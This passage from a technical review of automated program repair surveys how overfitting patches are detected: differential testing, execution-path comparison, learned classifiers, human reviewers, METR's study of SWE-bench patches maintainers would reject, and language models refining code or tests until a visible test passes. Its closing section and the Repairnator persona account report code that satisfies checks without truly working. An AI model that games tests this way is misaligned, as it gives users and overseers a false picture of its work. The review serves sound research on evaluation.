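- One patch returned 15.104412573075518 where the developers' version returned 15.104412573075516. The developers' version looks up small cases in a table, and the patch calculates them.
- Two alarms came from limitations in the developers' version. One of these patches reported an invalid number as an error, while the developers' version silently ignored it, so the patch was arguably better.

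Invalid inputs can cause false alarms because a correct program may do anything with them. A correct patch can therefore behave differently from the developers' code on such an input and fail a test based on what that code happened to do. A test generator can avoid this only if someone specifies which inputs are valid. PatchDiff, which later applied differential testing to patches written by language models, had the same problem.

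The researchers also read the 81 patches that had passed every generated test and found two more that were wrong. Both patches checked for an invalid number before a missing argument, while the developers' version checked in the opposite order. The order affects the result only when the argument is missing, and no generated test left it out.

### What different generators miss

*A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (Ye, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of generating tests for much smaller programs. QuixBugs contains 40 classic algorithms, such as sorting a list, each with a bug on a single line. Five repair tools produced 64 plausible patches for 15 of the programs.

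One method ran EvoSuite on the correct version of each program to generate tests. The other, InputSampling, drew 300 random inputs per program from a range the researchers specified by hand. The researchers also read every patch and called one incorrect only if they had a concrete counterexample. EvoSuite's tests rejected 29 patches, InputSampling rejected 17 and the researchers rejected 33. Together, the two automatic methods rejected 32, all of which the researchers also rejected.

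EvoSuite missed three wrong patches to a program that lists all subsets of a set, because its tests for that program ran the code without checking the results. InputSampling caught all three. Only the readers rejected a patch to a program that finds the next arrangement of a list. The patch goes wrong only on lists with repeated values, which neither method generated. Whether this is an error depends on whether the program has to handle such lists.

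Another rejection looks like a mistake. A program that factors a number should try 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors, and a patch made its loop continue until it finds one that works. Every whole number above 1 divides itself, so the loop always stops for these numbers, and the patch seems to give the right factors, only slowly. EvoSuite rejected the patch because the patched program crashes on 0, but Ye and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that the program accepts only integers greater than 1. InputSampling found no error in 300 attempts, which may have been the correct result.

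When no generated test fails, Ye and colleagues label the patch "unknown" instead of "correct". This is the right label, because the tests may have missed inputs that the patch handles incorrectly. Running the generator for longer doesn't help if it never produces the relevant kind of input, such as a missing argument or a list with repeats.

### Judging a patch without a reference

Developers with an open bug have only the faulty program, its tests and the patch. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, propose judging patches in this situation with two assumptions:

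- PATCH-SIM: a correct patch changes the program's behaviour little on tests that already passed, and more on tests that failed.
- TEST-SIM: if two tests take similar paths through the faulty program, they probably have the same result, so a new input that behaves like a failing test probably triggers the bug too.

They measure behaviour by recording the sequence of statements that a test executes. To compare two sequences a and b, they find the longest series of statements that appears in both in the same order, possibly with gaps. The distance between the sequences is

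distance(a, b) = 1 − (length of the longest shared series) / (length of the longer sequence)

Identical runs have distance 0, and runs with no statement in common have distance 1. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run Randoop on the faulty program for three minutes and keep up to 20 tests that reach the patched code.
2. Give each new test the label, passing or failing, of the existing test whose path it most resembles, and discard it if there is a tie. If there are no passing tests to compare it with, label it passing only if its distance from every failing test is at least 0.4.
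3. Run every test, old and new, on the program before and after the patch, and measure the distance between the two runs.
4. Reject the patch if the largest distance among the passing tests is at least 0.25, or at least as large as the average distance among the failing tests.

The method correctly flags a bad patch that jKali made to the charting library. Drawing a pie chart with no data crashed the program, so jKali made the drawing function return immediately. The existing tests all pass because they check only that drawing causes no error. But a test that used to draw a chart now skips the whole function, and the method detects the patch from this large change in the test's execution path.

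Xiong and colleagues tried the method on 139 patches from existing repair tools. It rejected 62 of the 110 that they considered incorrect and kept all 29 that they considered correct, which raised the share of correct patches from 21% to 38%. Most of the benefit came from the programs' existing tests, since the method still rejected 54 of the incorrect patches without any generated tests.

They chose the thresholds after a few attempts on a small set of patches, then checked how much the choice affected the results. Every value they tried from 0.15 to 0.25 for the limit on passing tests gave the same result. A limit of 0.05 rejected 71 wrong patches but also four correct ones.

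The method kept all 29 correct patches, but it may not do as well on others. When Xiong and colleagues ran it on 194 fixes written by developers, it rejected 16 (8%). In ten of these cases, the fix hardly changed how the program behaved on passing tests but did change which statements the program ran, for instance because the developers called a different function that does the same thing. A method that wrongly rejected 8% of all correct patches would still have about an 8% chance of keeping all 29.

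Some of the 29 were probably not correct either. They appear to include all ten of the jGenProg and Nopol patches that Martinez and colleagues had judged correct, and *Automated Patch Assessment* later used generated tests to show that four of those ten were wrong. If all ten were included, PATCH-SIM accepted four wrong patches that its evaluation counted as successes.

### The "@es" patch judged by its path

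Comparing execution paths can fail to distinguish Nopol's patch from the developers' fix, as it does in the function for converting words. Suppose each test calls the function on one word. For "off", the faulty version executes ten statements: three opening checks, a line that reads the first letter, the checks for "y" and "Y", a second line that reads the first letter, the checks for "t" and "T", and `return false`. With either patch, the function returns straight after the check for "Y", so it executes seven statements, six of them shared with the original run. The distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 for both.

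| Word | Faulty version | Nopol's patch | Developers' fix | Distance, Nopol's patch | Distance, developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tru | crash | false | false | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| yes | true | true | true | 0 | 0 |
| off | false | false | false | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| @es | false | true | false | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the suite contains "tru" and "yes", PATCH-SIM accepts both patches, because the passing test's run doesn't change and the failing test's run does. If the suite also contains "off", PATCH-SIM rejects both, because 0.4 is above the limit of 0.25.

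The method still accepts both patches when "@es" is generated as a test. With only "tru" and "yes" for comparison, the path of "@es" is closer to that of "tru" (distance 0.2) than to that of "yes" (0.5). TEST-SIM therefore labels "@es" as failing, although the faulty program handles it correctly, and under PATCH-SIM a correct patch should change its behaviour. DiffTGen and the random tests distinguish the patches because they compare the outputs, which are true for one patch and false for the other.

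This function is unusually short. Real tests usually execute far more code, so an early return changes a smaller part of the run. For passing tests, the average distance was 0.02 on the patches that Xiong and colleagues considered correct and 0.25 on those they considered incorrect. The assumption is useful on average but can fail on a particular patch.

### Comparing detection rates

The percentages reported for these methods often count different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the methods. In 2019, Le and others ran DiffTGen and Randoop on 189 patches, and the two tools together flagged 51 of them, or 27%. The random tests in *Automated Patch Assessment* exposed 72% of 381 patches, all labelled as overfitting. But the 189 patches included correct ones, which no method should reject. *Automated Patch Assessment* counts 135 overfitting patches in the earlier study, so if all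 51 flagged patches were among them, the rate would be 38%. Wu and colleagues note that the two studies also used different patches, time limits and ways of deciding which patches were wrong.

False alarms raise the same problem. *Automated Patch Assessment* reports a rate of 2.3% (6 of 257) and contrasts it with PATCH-SIM's 8% on developers' fixes. However, 160 of the 257 patches were copies of the reference, so they could hardly cause a false alarm, and another 12 were wrong. That leaves 85 correct patches that differed from the reference, and 6 false alarms out of 85 is a rate of 7%. Developers' fixes are also more complex than most patches from repair tools, and later reassessments of PATCH-SIM on other collections gave different rates.

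A fairer comparison is possible on the 20 overfitting patches that appear in both the PATCH-SIM experiment and *Automated Patch Assessment*. The random tests exposed 18 of them, and PATCH-SIM rejected 10, including the two that the random tests missed. The random tests had the advantage of using the developers' fix, which PATCH-SIM is designed to work without.

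## Predicting correctness from the patch itself

Other methods judge a patch mainly from its code, rather than by generating tests or comparing execution paths. Most are classifiers trained on patches labelled correct or overfitting. They work only if correct patches differ from overfitting ones in ways that show in the code.

### What the methods measure

The simplest rules assume that a correct patch changes little. The repair tools S3, ssFix and CapGen score how closely the patched code resembles the original and rank the closest matches first.

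*Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (2019) presents ODS, which learns to distinguish overfitting patches from correct ones using 202 hand-designed features. Most of the features describe the changed code and its surroundings, and the rest cover known repair patterns, variable scope and similarity. ODS combines them using a set of decision trees, each of which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

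Other classifiers use learned embeddings instead of hand-designed features. A language model such as BERT turns the code before and after the patch into two lists of numbers, and the classifier compares them.

A language model can also rank patches without any labels. It assigns each token t (a word or symbol) a probability p(t) given the code around it, and the patch gets the score

entropy = −Σ log p(t)

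A low score means the code is natural according to the model. The sum also penalises long code, but dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes that penalty.

### ComPass from start to finish

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, train a BERT-based classifier as follows.

1. Rewrite 485,106 unlabelled code snippets with 18 rules that preserve their meaning, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. This produces 1,234,020 new snippets.
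2. Train BERT to give snippets with the same meaning similar embeddings and other snippets different ones. This is called contrastive learning.
3. Take 2,274 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs, each labelled correct or overfitting, and expand them to 10,983 with the same rules.
4. Combine the embeddings of each patch's code, and train BERT and a classifier together to predict the label.
5. Give the trained model a new patch. It returns a verdict of correct or overfitting.

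For example, the model should learn that "if a > b return a, otherwise return b" means the same as "if a <= b return b, otherwise return a". The researchers chose BERT partly because it was not trained on source code, so it can't have memorised the developers' fixes.

ComPass labelled 88.35% of the patches correctly, and the contrastive step raised accuracy by 4.11%. But the rewrites mainly train the model to ignore some differences, while the correctness of many patches depends on a tiny difference, such as `>` instead of `>=`. The model probably has to learn those differences from the labelled patches, which are far fewer.

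### Adding conditions inferred from test runs

*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) combines code embeddings with information from running the program. It uses a tool called Daikon to infer invariants, which are conditions that held throughout the test runs. It treats invariants shared by the faulty program and the developers' fix as correct behaviour, and those found only in the faulty program as signs of the bug. It rejects a patch that breaks the first kind or keeps the second. If this finds no fault, a classifier uses the embeddings to compare the patch's code with the faulty program and the developers' fix.

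One bug made an optimisation routine loop forever. Kali's patch returned after the first pass, so the routine stopped but no longer optimised anything. For both the faulty version and the developers' fixed version, Daikon inferred that the iteration counter was larger after the call than before. For Kali's version, it inferred that the counter was always larger by exactly one, so Invalidator rejected the patch. This result depends on the tests, because if every test had needed only one pass, Daikon would have inferred the same invariant for the developers' version.

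Invalidator caught 79% of 508 overfitting patches, compared with 51% using the invariants alone. Of the patches it rejected, 97% were overfitting, which implies that it wrongly rejected about a dozen of the 377 correct ones. Invalidator needs the developers' fix, so it can help researchers evaluate repair tools but can't help with an open bug.

### How a useless classifier can score 96%

Two common measures describe how well a classifier finds overfitting patches:

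precision = overfitting patches rejected / all patches rejected

recall = overfitting patches rejected / all overfitting patches

Neither measure directly shows how many correct patches a method keeps. *A Large-Scale Empirical Review of Patch Correctness Checking Approaches* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested existing methods on 1,988 plausible patches from the repair tool PraPR, of which 83 were correct and 1,905 overfitting. The table also includes a rule that rejects every patch.

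| Method | Overfitting patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correct patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every patch | 1,905 | 83 | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% | 0% |
| S3's similarity rule | 1,826 | 79 | 95.9% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 4.8% |
| Opad with EvoSuite tests | 267 | 2 | 99.3% | 14.0% | 17.5% | 97.6% |

S3 kept only four correct patches, although its precision and recall look excellent. In this experiment it accepted the 83 patches it ranked highest, and a random 83 would have included 3.5 correct ones on average. Opad, which rejects patches that crash on generated tests, has by far the worst accuracy but is much safer to use. Even so, only 4.7% of the 1,719 patches it kept were correct, compared with 4.2% before filtering.

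ComPass's reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about half of its test patches were correct, and that it identified about 88% of the correct patches and about 88% of the incorrect ones. If it did equally well on the PraPR patches, it would keep about 73 correct patches and more than 200 incorrect ones, so roughly three out of four patches it accepted would be incorrect.

### The same methods on a fuller set of patches

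Earlier comparisons used a narrower mix of patches. *Automated patch correctness assessment* (Wang et al., 2021) supplied the standard collection of 902 patches from 21 repair tools, 248 of them correct. Most of these tools stop at the first plausible patch, so the collection leaves out the wrong patches further down their lists.

PraPR edits compiled Java code directly, which makes it fast enough to try every patch in its search space. It checked all 3,704 candidates for one bug in 149 seconds, while another tool, TBar, needed 34 seconds for a single candidate. For one bug in a maths library, PraPR found 39 plausible patches, while the 21 other tools together found seven.

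| Method | Wang's set: overfitting rejected | Wang's set: correct kept | PraPR: overfitting rejected | PraPR: correct kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3's similarity rule | 79% | 45% | 96% | 5% |
| Anti-patterns (forbidden edits) | 33% | 85% | 19% | 66% |
| Opad with EvoSuite tests | 14% | 100% | 14% | 98% |
| PATCH-SIM (supported patches only) | 39% | 78% | 43% | 70% |

S3's drop from 45% to 5% is partly an artefact, because the experiment lets it accept only as many patches as there are correct ones in the set. Random selection would keep 27% of the correct patches in Wang's set and 4% in PraPR's. But Yang and colleagues also built balanced samples of 271 correct and 271 overfitting patches, where random selection would keep half of the correct ones. S3, ssFix and CapGen kept between 44% and 49%, which is no better than chance.

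The three rules also ranked patches poorly. For bugs with both correct and incorrect patches, PraPR produced 9.6 patches on average, and the first correct one came between positions 6.3 and 7.2, depending on the rule. A random order would put it at about 5.3 or earlier. Ranking by a language model's entropy improved on the best rule by about a third, which puts the first correct patch near position 4. This method needs no labels, but a developer would still read about three wrong patches first.

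The similarity rules fail because PraPR makes small edits, so its wrong patches also resemble the original code. In one patch, PraPR replaced an `if` condition with `false`. This has the same effect as deleting the whole block, but S3 measures a distance of 6 for the edit and 51 for the deletion. A rule that prefers small changes therefore favours the edit over the equivalent deletion.

ODS also misses overfitting in small edits, since most of them leave the majority of its features unchanged. For one charting bug, PraPR produced 103 plausible patches. ODS accepted 23, though only two were correct, and 11 of the 23 replaced the same function call with different ones. This bug alone supplied 5% of all the patches in the set, which shows how much a single bug can affect the totals.

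PATCH-SIM kept every correct patch in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, but it rejected three of the ten correct PraPR patches it could process. One of the three fixed the bug in which `fa * fb >= 0` should have been `fa * fb > 0`. PATCH-SIM rejected it because the fix makes some passing tests skip an exception. PATCH-SIM also rejected 65 of 175 developers' fixes (37%), compared with 8% in the original study.

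### Repairs lost to filtering

A filter that rejects a correct patch loses the repair only if no other correct patch for the same bug remains. Song and Oh (2025) therefore counted repaired bugs as well as patches in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*.

Two patches can look almost identical when only one is correct. In one example, both patches change a check from "is not null" to "is null", where null means that a variable refers to no object. The correct patch makes the function return early when there is no data, which prevents a crash. The wrong one makes the function return nothing when the object exists, and crash when it tries to get the mean of a missing object. ODS rejected both patches. PATCH-SIM rejected the correct one because it changed the execution path of passing tests.

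PRISM instead analyses what the program can do before and after the patch. It records whether the patch adds, removes or preserves properties such as possible crashes, unused variables and functions that always return the same value. It uses 66 such features to learn a logical formula that describes correct patches. Training looks for a formula that rejects as many wrong patches as possible while keeping at least 90% of the correct ones in the training data.

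Song and Oh applied five methods to the ranked patches of ten repair tools. A bug counts once for each tool that repaired it.

| Method | Correct patch ranked first | Any correct patch left | Wrong patches left | Patches read to reach the first correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 213 | 1,348 | 609 |
| PATCH-SIM | 127 | 156 | 1,125 | 490 |
| ODS | 58 | 69 | 277 | 100 |
| Shibboleth | 152 | 213 | 1,348 | 555 |
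| Hand-written rules | 174 | 200 | 707 | 286 |
| PRISM | 185 | 213 | 1,019 | 537 |

ODS reduced the number of patches read the most, mainly because it left far fewer repairs to find. PATCH-SIM also reduced the number of patches read, but it raised the average per repair from 2.9 to 3.1.

Shibboleth only reorders patches. Its paper, *Patch Correctness Assessment in Automated Program Repair*, reports an accuracy of 88.7%, but in Song and Oh's evaluation it moved a wrong patch ahead of the correct one more often than the reverse. The repair tools already ranked a correct patch first in 176 of the 213 cases where they had one, so reordering can easily make the ranking worse. Song and Oh also had to retrain Shibboleth without its exact settings, which may have reduced its performance.

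PRISM was the only method that increased the number of correct patches ranked first, though the gain was 9 out of a possible 37. Its developers chose the 90% threshold because it removed the most wrong patches without reducing the number of repairs, so the comparison somewhat favours PRISM. PRISM still did better in a separate test that varied the thresholds of all the learned methods. When both kept 90% of correct patches, PRISM rejected 34% of the wrong ones, while a standard classifier using ODS's features rejected 20%.

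The hand-written rules may suit some developers better than PRISM does, because they cut the reading by more than half, though they lost 13 repairs. Their designers based them on PRISM's learned formulas, so they aren't an independent alternative.

Song and Oh left a method based on a large language model out of their comparison because they found it hard to apply to new patches. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that judges patches directly would keep more of the correct ones.

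### Duplicate patches and unreliable labels

Most of these classifiers learn from patches for the same few hundred Defects4J bugs, and many of the patches are nearly identical. Song and Oh collected 4,019 patches from earlier datasets and developers' fixes, but only 1,829 remained after they removed duplicates and patches that didn't compile or pass the tests. Wu and colleagues point out that a random split can put closely related patches in both the training and the test data. A classifier can then do well by recognising a bug it has already seen. PRISM's evaluation avoids this by training on five projects and testing on the sixth.

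Repair tools generate so few correct patches that researchers often add developers' fixes to the training data. For ODS, the overfitting examples came from repair tools and the correct ones from developers. A classifier could do well on such data by learning to distinguish human-written code from tool-generated code. But this can't fully explain ODS's results, because Yang and colleagues found that ODS also rejected many developers' fixes.

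Datasets also reuse labels from earlier papers. Generated tests had already shown that some patches labelled correct were wrong. A classifier trained on such labels learns the mistakes, and if the test data contain the same mistakes, repeating them raises its measured accuracy. Song and Oh therefore relabelled all their patches by hand.

Many patches have no label at all, because they pass the tests and nobody has reviewed them. Researchers often count these as incorrect, which can decide which method appears to win. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, proposes calculating the result for every possible value of the missing labels. Suppose selectors A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

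- On the first bug, A's patch is correct and B's is wrong.
- On the second, both choose the same patch.
- On the third, A chooses an unreviewed patch a, and B's patch is wrong.
- On the fourth, A's patch is wrong, and B chooses an unreviewed patch b.

A's lead in success rate is (1 + a − b)/4, where a and b are each 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The lead is between 0 and 50 percentage points, so A may be better or the two may tie. A test that proves b wrong would show that A is better, but if a test proved only a wrong, a tie would still be possible.

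Testing can't settle every comparison between selectors, because it can prove a patch wrong but not right. If two selectors would tie when every unreviewed patch is counted as wrong, further tests can't show which is better. In one such case, Nafis used 34.7 hours of computing on tests without a result, then settled the comparison in 0.8 hours by rerunning the developers' fix.

The study covers 55,466 candidate patches that language models wrote for 488 Defects4J bugs. A learned selector beat simpler methods in all 16 comparisons. The existing labels were enough to decide 12 of them, and the other four required further evidence. On two other benchmarks, the selector lost to a method that picks the patch the models generated most often.

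Some of the recorded test failures were also wrong. Language models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and these copies should pass the tests. On bugs where both GPT-4 and the model RepairLLaMA produced such copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. A classifier trained on those records would learn to reject some of the developers' fixes.

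## What developers and maintainers say of patches that pass

Many of the labels used to train those classifiers are human judgements. The people responsible for a project's code also decide whether to accept a patch. Researchers have asked people whether they can follow a generated patch, whether it fixes the bug, and whether they would merge it. The answers can differ a lot for the same patch.

### Easy to follow and still wrong

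*A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (Fry, Landau and Weimer, 2012) compared GenProg's patches with developers' fixes from the same C programs. The researchers showed people 50-line extracts and asked questions a maintainer might have, such as what value a variable holds on a certain line. Of the 157 participants, 116 came from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and the rest were students. The researchers kept data only from the 102 who answered accurately enough.

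Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of patch, but their speed did. They took 20.9% longer to reach a correct answer about the developers' fixes than about the faulty original. With GenProg's patches they took 10.6% less time than with the original, but only when the patches carried an automatically generated comment describing the change. Without that comment, they were no faster. The developers' fixes carried only their commit messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the comment.

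One of the paper's examples shows how little participants' accuracy has to do with a patch's correctness. A PHP function treated "abc" and "abcde" as equal because it compared too few characters. The developers removed the check that shortened the comparison. GenProg edited a different function, which strips unwanted characters from the ends of strings. Judging by the code in the paper, the patched function shortens every string by one character without checking which character it removes, so a string ending in three spaces keeps at least two of them. Fry and colleagues call the two patches functionally equivalent because both pass the test for the bug and 8,471 others. GenProg's patch probably passed because its PHP harness was faulty. Participants answered questions about this patch, shown with its comment, 6.05% more accurately than questions about the original code.

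Qi and colleagues later questioned the relevance of a study of understandability that doesn't expose obviously incorrect patches. They also found the result less surprising because most of GenProg's patches amount to a deletion, which leaves less code to understand. Fry and colleagues had stated that they were not addressing correctness. But they used 18 GenProg patches, each for a different defect, and Qi and colleagues counted only two defects in the whole benchmark that GenProg fixed correctly. By that count, at least 16 of the 18 patches were wrong, and the study's questions gave participants no reason to notice.

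### Thirty-five professionals and 189 patches

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2019), Le, Bao and colleagues asked 35 professional developers, nearly all from two large software companies, to judge the correctness of 189 patches from eight repair tools. Five developers judged each patch. They saw it beside the reference patch, with the source files and the failing tests, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent.

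All five agreed on 118 patches, calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct. With "don't know" answers excluded, they agreed on 155. A majority chose the same label for 187 of the 189 patches. The table compares these majority labels with those that researchers who build repair tools had published earlier.

| Researchers' label | Majority: correct | Majority: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 10 |
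| Incorrect | 2 | 133 |
| Unknown | 0 | 9 |

The researchers and the professionals mostly agreed, but when they didn't, it was usually the researchers who called the patch correct. All five professionals rejected six patches that the researchers had called correct, but they never all accepted a patch that the researchers had called incorrect.

The professionals may have been wrong about some patches. Each agreed to spend up to an hour judging 27 patches, or a little over two minutes per patch, while Martinez and colleagues spent more than ten days on 84. The professionals rejected one patch that Martinez and colleagues had accepted, a version of Nopol's stopwatch repair. A sequence of calls on which the two versions report different times would settle the disagreement, but more votes would not.

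Asking whether a patch is equivalent to the developers' fix also favours patches that resemble that fix. If the requirement allows more than one behaviour, a patch may meet it and still behave differently from the fix, and someone asked about equivalence should then answer "no". Code that behaves correctly may also look unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches accepted as correct, in which 45 differed textually from the developers' version and some changed a different place in the program.

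Le and colleagues used generated tests to show that 51 patches were wrong, of which DiffTGen caught 27 and Randoop 31. The professionals had already rejected all 51 by majority, along with 101 that neither tool caught. This suggests that people find far more wrong patches than generated tests do, at least when they can see the right answer. The tests were still useful for four patches that the researchers had labelled "unknown" or "correct".

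### What a bad patch does to the person debugging

Qi and colleagues recommended Kali because even a wrong patch may help a developer find the faulty code. A year earlier, Tao, Kim and colleagues had tested this idea on people, using patches from other tools (*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, 2014).

In one study, 95 graduate students, software engineers and Mechanical Turk workers worked on five real Java bugs. For each bug, a participant received one of three hints: the name of the faulty method, a patch from GenProg, or a patch from a rival tool, PAR. In earlier work, 85 developers and students had ranked these patches by acceptability. Both patches for each bug had reportedly passed all its tests. Participants then wrote their own fixes, and three graders compared these with the developers' intended behaviour.

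| Hint | Fixes submitted | Correct fixes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 52 (48%) | 17.3 minutes |
| Higher-ranked patch | 116 | 82 (71%) | 14.7 minutes |
| Lower-ranked patch | 112 | 37 (33%) | 16.3 minutes |

The gain from the better patch is solid, and it was largest on the hardest bug, where 70% of the fixes were correct with that patch and none were correct with either of the other hints. The harm from the worse patch is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after Tao and colleagues adjusted for the bug and the participant's background (p = 0.09). Experience didn't obviously protect participants from this harm, since the share of correct fixes among those with above-average experience dropped from 60% to 45%.

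The patch people ranked higher could still be wrong. For one bug, in which `fa * fb >= 0` should have been `fa * fb > 0`, both patches were wrong. One of them, as printed, changes the condition to "`fa * fb > 0` or `fa * fb >= 0`", which is true in exactly the same cases as before. It is hard to see how that patch passed a test for the bug. The other replaces the condition with a check for a missing function, so the program no longer raises the error when it should.

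A passing test suite doesn't distinguish helpful patches from misleading ones. Some participants spotted the misleading ones themselves. One noticed that a patch "looked like it deleted the block of code". Another warned that such patches could give less experienced developers "the wrong lead".

### Patches offered to working projects

Repairnator, a bot that watches open-source projects on GitHub for failing tests and runs repair tools on the bugs it can reproduce, sent its patches to the projects' developers, who have a stake in the program that participants in an experiment lack. Urli and Seinturier (2018) report in *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* that the bot had studied 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects since February 2017 and had produced patches for 15 bugs. That is about one patched bug for every 770 failures, so the bot was limited more by how rarely it produced a patch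 than by reviewers' standards. Developers had permanently merged five of its patches by the time of *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018). The two counts may not cover the same patches, so they don't give an acceptance rate.

The bot's makers submitted the patches under the name of Luc, an invented junior developer with a profile picture. They explain in *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (2019) that developers may refuse even a correct patch, for example because it doesn't match the project's programming style. The false name guards against another reason for refusal, prejudice towards bots. But a maintainer who knew that a tool had searched for any edit that passes the tests might have read the patch more suspiciously.

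Facebook tried a similar system, SapFix, on its own code. According to *Automated Program Repair Deployed at Facebook*, SapFix built 165 candidate patches for 57 crashes in its first three months. Of the 131 patches that passed all the tests, SapFix reported 55 to developers. That is nearly one per crash, so most of the other 76 were probably alternatives to a patch already reported. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* says that engineers confirm every fix, and that human reviewers accepted some and pushed them to production.

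Even a full count of acceptances would be hard to interpret. In *SapFix*, Marginean, Bader and colleagues (2019) remark that developers may prefer to "clone-and-own" a proposed fix, copying it and reworking it as their own. A developer who does this has found the patch useful without accepting it. The rework may have been cosmetic, or it may have corrected an overfitting patch, and an acceptance count does not distinguish the two.

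### Maintainers on patches that passed SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, and a patch succeeds if it passes the tests chosen for its issue. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, hired four active maintainers of three of those projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) without knowing who or what had written each one. Five language models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 had written them, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

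The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, mixed in with the agents' patches. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, rejecting about 15. Without this control, every rejection would count against the agents. The published averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agents' passing patches. METR divides the agents' acceptance rates by the human rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores are still 24 percentage points below the benchmark's on average, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

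The adjustment treats the human patches as a fair standard, which is only partly true. They had gone through review and revision, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. Other choices favoured the agents, as METR asked the reviewers to ignore missing tests and removed stray debugging files from the agents' patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that about half of the passing solutions "would never get merged". "Never" is too strong for a first draft, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

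For the study of overfitting, the reasons for rejection are more important than the total. Maintainers chose one main reason for each:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, ignores the project's conventions, or has similar faults.

Some rejections had no recorded reason, and only the top two reasons describe overfitting. A patch with poor code quality may behave correctly on every input, so "half would be rejected" is not an overfitting rate and can't be compared with the 2% figure for correct patches that Qi and colleagues found for GenProg and its successors. The mix of reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally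 wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 wrote noticeably lower-quality code than the Claude models.

Maintainers also rated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to something they could merge. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, about 85% of the human patches qualified, but the agents' success rates were still roughly half their benchmark scores. This suggests that fussiness about the last details doesn't fully explain the gap. The evidence that the gap is widening over time is much weaker, and the trend loses statistical significance when only models that led the field at release are included. The study covers 95 issues and no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so its exact rates may not apply to later agents.

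### What reviewers miss

Reviewers in these studies disagreed partly because some of them misread the patches. Le and colleagues asked 11 professionals who had disagreed with the majority on a patch to look at it again, without telling them that they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five of those changed their answer. The three graders in the debugging experiment initially disagreed on 54 of the 337 fixes, mostly because they had misunderstood what some of the fixes did. After clearing this up and grading again, they still disagreed on 11.

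Participants in the maintainability study were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence had a correlation of only 0.18 with whether their answers were correct, and their ratings of the code's maintainability had a correlation of only 0.13. One Wireshark patch had clear indentation and many comments, which participants considered signs of good code, but only 20% of answers about it were correct, compared with 57.2% across the study.

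Some faults are hard to see by reading a patch, such as the misplaced statement in two of the patches that *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* exposed. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR could not run the tests, because the patches were based on old versions of the projects. They also knew that nearly all the patches had passed, which may have made them look less for broken behaviour and comment more on style. METR separately checked 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the benchmark. A maintainer approved a failing patch for one of these issues, which METR attributes to the tests rejecting a valid solution.

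Human fixes that pass review have the same weakness. Developers had committed and later reverted fourteen of the patches in the maintainability study. Fry and colleagues also cite an analysis of twelve years of patches to several operating systems, in which 15% to 24% of the fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users.

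## Language models that repair code against visible tests

SWE-bench hides the tests that decide its scores, so the models whose patches METR's maintainers reviewed could not see them. In everyday work a model can usually see some tests, because the project already has a suite, the user adds a test for the bug, or the model writes one itself and edits the code until the test passes. GenProg received only a pass or a fail for each test, but a language model can also read the bug report, which may describe in general what the fix should do, and the test, which shows exactly what will be checked.

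### Repairing against a generated test

In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the 2015 student-program experiment to 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used one test to guide the repair and hidden tests to evaluate it.

1. Agentless, a repair system, has a language model narrow the bug down to particular files, functions and lines. It then generates several patches and selects one.
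2. A second system, e-Otter++, has a model write a test from the bug report, without access to the developers' fix. This is the visible test.
3. The researchers run the visible test on the old code and on the patched code. The patch passes if the test fails on the old code and succeeds on the new.
4. The developers' hidden tests then judge the patches that passed.

When a patch did not pass in step 3, a model read the test, the changed functions and the logs, decided whether the code or the test was at fault, and edited one of them. This refinement loop ran for up to 15 rounds.

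| | Patches that passed the visible test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patch | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first patch | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

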